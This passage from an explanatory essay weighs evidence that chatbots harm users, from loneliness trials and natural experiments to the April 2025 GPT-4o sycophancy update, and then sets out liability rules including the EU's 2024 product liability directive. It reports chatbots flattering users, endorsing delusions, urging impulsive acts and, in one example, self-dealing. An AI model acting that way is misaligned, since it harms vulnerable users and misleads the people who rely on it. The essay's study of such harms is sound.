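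In the best 2026 trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days, and used a browser extension to block 36 web addresses. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, even though most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The 14-day group was still less lonely two weeks after the trial. Mood and general well-being didn't measurably change.

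| Trial | People | Length | What differed | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Neutral voice instead of text | Loneliness −0.04 on a scale of 1 to 4; dependence −0.07 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | 800 | One conversation | Sycophantic answers | Feeling in the right +1.0 on a 7-point scale; willingness to repair the conflict −0.5 |
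| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic instead of neutral answers | Satisfaction with social life −0.2 standard deviations |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Friend-like instead of distant manner | Sadness at parting +6 on a scale of 0 to 100; emotional health unchanged |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | 14 days without AI instead of one | Loneliness −0.1 standard deviations |

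Zhao and colleagues' result is a bit fragile. They planned their study to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found. Only 74% of the one-day group finished, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, and about a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group didn't fully comply. Participants also knew which group they were in, and they were paid $80 for the longer abstinence but only about $6 for the shorter one.

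Experiments with products built for companionship often find benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness over periods of up to a week, about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a human peer every day worked better than texting a chatbot. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because talking to a chatbot can make someone feel better in the short term and still replace a phone call that would have helped more in the long run.

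### What short trials miss

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is small for one person, but it can push many people past a threshold. If loneliness follows a bell curve and everyone's score rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the share of people above a level that 5% used to exceed grows to 6.1%. Among 100 million users, that would be 1.1 million more very lonely people. The relative risk would be only about 1.2, too low for any of them to use it to pass the doubling test. The calculation assumes that everyone's score rises equally. A large effect on a few people could produce the same average, and the number of additional very lonely people could then be much higher, or lower if those affected started far below the threshold.

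These trials were all far too small to detect a rare injury. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in emergencies from 2.0 to 2.6 per thousand a year, researchers would need about 100,000 people in each group for a year. A four-week trial would need about 1.3 million in each. The five trials in the table had fewer than 6,000 participants in total, so a finding of "no effect on well-being" provides almost no evidence about suicide or psychosis.

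Some of the most informative trials would be unethical. Researchers can't assign people with a history of psychosis to a chatbot they expect to confirm delusions, and if they monitor participants properly, they will try to prevent the injuries the trial is meant to count. They could instead compare safer versions with the current one, as drug researchers compare a new treatment with the usual one. Companies already assign users at random when they test new models, so they could run large enough trials, but they would have to measure health as well as satisfaction.

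### Natural experiments

When a company releases a feature in one country before another, or withdraws a model overnight, the timing can partly substitute for random assignment. Researchers call this a natural experiment. Suppose monthly psychiatric emergencies rise from 200 to 230 per million people after a chatbot launches in one country. Over the same period, they rise from 180 to 195 in a second country that doesn't have the chatbot yet. This suggests that 15 of the 30 extra emergencies per million would have happened anyway, and the chatbot may have caused the other 15.

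This method, called difference-in-differences, depends on the two countries otherwise following the same trend. Researchers can check whether they did before the launch, but they can't rule out a later event that affected only one country, such as a new crisis hotline that led more people to seek emergency care.

Researchers have used the method to study AI, though for milder outcomes. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the fact that Change.org gave an AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, with developers in France or Portugal.

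The Change.org study compared people who had access to the tool with people who didn't, regardless of whether they used it. A study of injuries should do the same, because distress can lead people to use a chatbot but doesn't affect when it launches. However, including non-users dilutes the effect. If a chatbot raises the rate of emergencies by 30% among its users and a tenth of the country uses it, the national rate rises by only 3%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

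Outages are even more random but usually last only hours. They might reveal an immediate effect, such as fewer impulsive decisions, but a few hours without a chatbot won't end a delusion. Kirk and colleagues also mention reports of people becoming distressed when they lost access to an AI companion, so an outage can itself cause harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

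The update was an excellent natural experiment in one respect, because OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance and users' distress therefore can't explain why they received it. It was otherwise a poor one, because it reached everyone almost at once, leaving no country for comparison, and lasted only about four days. An illness that takes months to develop wouldn't show up as a sharp rise that week. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also gained memory across conversations in the same month as the update, so researchers who found more injuries in May than in March couldn't tell which change was responsible.

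A large number of users could partly make up for the short duration. Suppose 100 million people used the update for four days, and their normal rate of emergencies was 2.0 per thousand a year. They would have had about 2,200 emergencies in four days anyway, and a 30% increase would have added about 660. The increase would be clear in complete records. But a hospital network with 200,000 patients, all of them users, would expect four or five emergencies and about one extra, so no single network could detect the increase.

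A good study would therefore need data from both OpenAI and many health systems. OpenAI would have to provide records of which model version each account used and when, and the health systems would have to provide records of emergencies and deaths that doctors made without reference to chatbots. Researchers would have to link the two sets of records with users' consent or under strict privacy controls, and the data would have to cover several months before and after the update. Users of other chatbots could serve as a comparison group.

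Before the launch, OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which is better than a natural experiment because users are usually assigned to versions of the product at random. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how they used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI launched it even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The group was probably too small to reveal rare injuries, but OpenAI could have compared how often the two versions endorsed a delusion or a plan to stop taking medication.

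No published study appears to have linked the update to measured injuries in this way. Morrin and colleagues come closest on timing. They analyzed 185 reports that a support group collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. But the group collected the reports from August 2025 to February 2026, so recent cases were probably more likely to reach it, and more people were using chatbots by then. Morrin and colleagues describe the reports as an early warning and not as evidence of causation.

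Researchers can use hospital records to find cases without relying on people to volunteer their stories. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients at a US medical center and found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. Doctors documented 24 of these cases after GPT-4o's original release in May 2024, compared with about 16 if the cases had been spread evenly over the study period. More chatbot users and more doctors asking about chatbots could explain the difference, and Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

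They also suggest that their rate, 0.013% of patients, fits OpenAI's published figure for possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI counted users in a single week, while the hospital counted patients over more than three years and could find only those whose doctors had mentioned AI. The 28 cases are probably an undercount of patients with such experiences, but some of those patients might have become worse even without the chatbot.

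Other studies of version changes measured users' reactions instead of injuries. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 reviews of Character.AI's app to the version available at the time and found that some releases received worse ratings. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) analyzed posts from the first 48 hours after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users expressed attachment to the old model in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

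That replacement may offer a better natural experiment than the April update. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after they protested. Researchers could therefore compare how emergencies changed among paying and free users. The two groups probably differ in many ways, but that matters less if their emergency rates followed similar trends before August. Researchers would also have to separate the benefits of losing a sycophantic model from users' grief at losing a model they were attached to.

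### Paying for a share of the risk

Proportional liability makes a company pay each injured person a share of their loss equal to the probability that the company caused the injury. If a company caused 600 of 2,600 emergencies and each emergency cost $100,000, each person would receive about $23,000. The company would pay $60 million in total, which is the cost of the 600 emergencies it caused.

Proportional liability also avoids the jump that the 50% threshold caused in the brokerage example. If the relative risk rose from 1.9 to 2.1, the company's bill would rise from $180 million to $220 million, while under the doubling rule it could go from nothing to $420 million. But the payment is only as accurate as the study behind it. In the original example, the attributable fraction could reasonably be anywhere from 18% to 27% because of chance alone, which would make the total anywhere from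 $48 million to $71 million. Reverse causation could make it wrong by far more.

Some US states already accept a version of this idea, called loss of chance, in malpractice cases. Suppose a patient with a blood clot had a 40% chance of survival with prompt treatment and a 15% chance after following advice to wait. The patient would probably have died anyway, so the family would lose under the usual rule. Under loss of chance, the injury is the lost 25 percentage points, and the family can recover a quarter of the damages. Courts have mostly confined the doctrine to medical care, so a family suing a chatbot company would have to persuade a court to extend it.

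Market-share liability doesn't help a chatbot user prove that the product caused an injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women blamed their cancers on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but couldn't identify which manufacturer had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from companies that together had a substantial share of the market, with each company paying in proportion to its share. A chatbot user usually knows which company's product they used but can't prove that it caused the injury.

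Market-share liability, which some courts applied to the drug DES, might help someone who used several chatbots and no longer has the conversations. But DES pills had essentially the same formula whoever made them, whereas chatbots differ between companies. Suppose company A has 70% of conversations and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000, while company B has 30% and gives five in 10,000. B then produces 68% of the dangerous answers, but a court that divided damages by market share would charge A for 70% of the harm. The court would have to divide damages by each company's share of the risk instead, which would require an estimate of how often each company's chatbot gives dangerous answers.

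### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law for products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date. EU countries must write the rules into national law by December 9, 2026. The 1985 law continues to apply to older products, so courts may have to decide whether a new model inside an existing chatbot counts as a new product.

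The directive expressly treats software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems, however a company supplies them. It applies to free chatbots as well as paid ones, but not to open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A company can't use its contract with the user to exclude this liability.

Only certain losses count, including death, physical injury, medically recognized damage to psychological health, and damage to private property or data. A psychotic episode would qualify, but a slight rise in loneliness wouldn't, and neither would the money that customers lost to the Self-Dealing Chatbot. Claimants have to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence.

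A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and the effects of any continued learning by the product. They can also consider a recall or other safety measure by the company, which might include withdrawing a sycophantic update. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. A company may escape liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge available at the time couldn't have revealed the defect to anyone. It generally can't escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after the product's release if a software update under its control caused it.

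The directive's disclosure rule addresses the circular problem that Cen and colleagues describe, in which plaintiffs need a company's evidence to justify asking for it. Once claimants present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties, such as other users whose conversations are in the logs. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with undocumented log fields.

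If the company doesn't disclose what it has to, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Two further presumptions can help with causation:

- If the claimant has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
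- If the claimant faces excessive difficulty, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever one the claimant has shown to be likely. This applies only if the difficulty remains after disclosure.

The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

Earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice may help claimants use statistics to show a defect. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case, *Boston Scientific*, about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The court held that if a group of devices had a significantly higher failure rate than normal, every device in the group could count as defective without proof that the one in a particular patient was faulty. A claimant could similarly argue that a chatbot with an abnormally high rate of dangerous answers is defective, whatever it wrote to other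 users. The analogy is imperfect because a bad answer does harm only if someone follows it, whereas a patient can't choose to ignore a pacemaker.

The presumptions are less likely to help someone with only a 23% chance that the chatbot caused their emergency. That figure alone doesn't make a causal link likely, so it wouldn't satisfy the rule on excessive difficulty. The presumption about typical damage looks more promising. If a claimant proves that a chatbot's tendency to endorse delusions was a defect, a court could find that a psychotic episode is typical of that defect. But the company could then use the same study to argue that 77% of such episodes would have happened anyway. The directive doesn't say whether that is enough to rebut the presumption, and courts in different EU countries may disagree. A log that shows the delusion growing from one conversation to the next would be much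 harder for the company to rebut.
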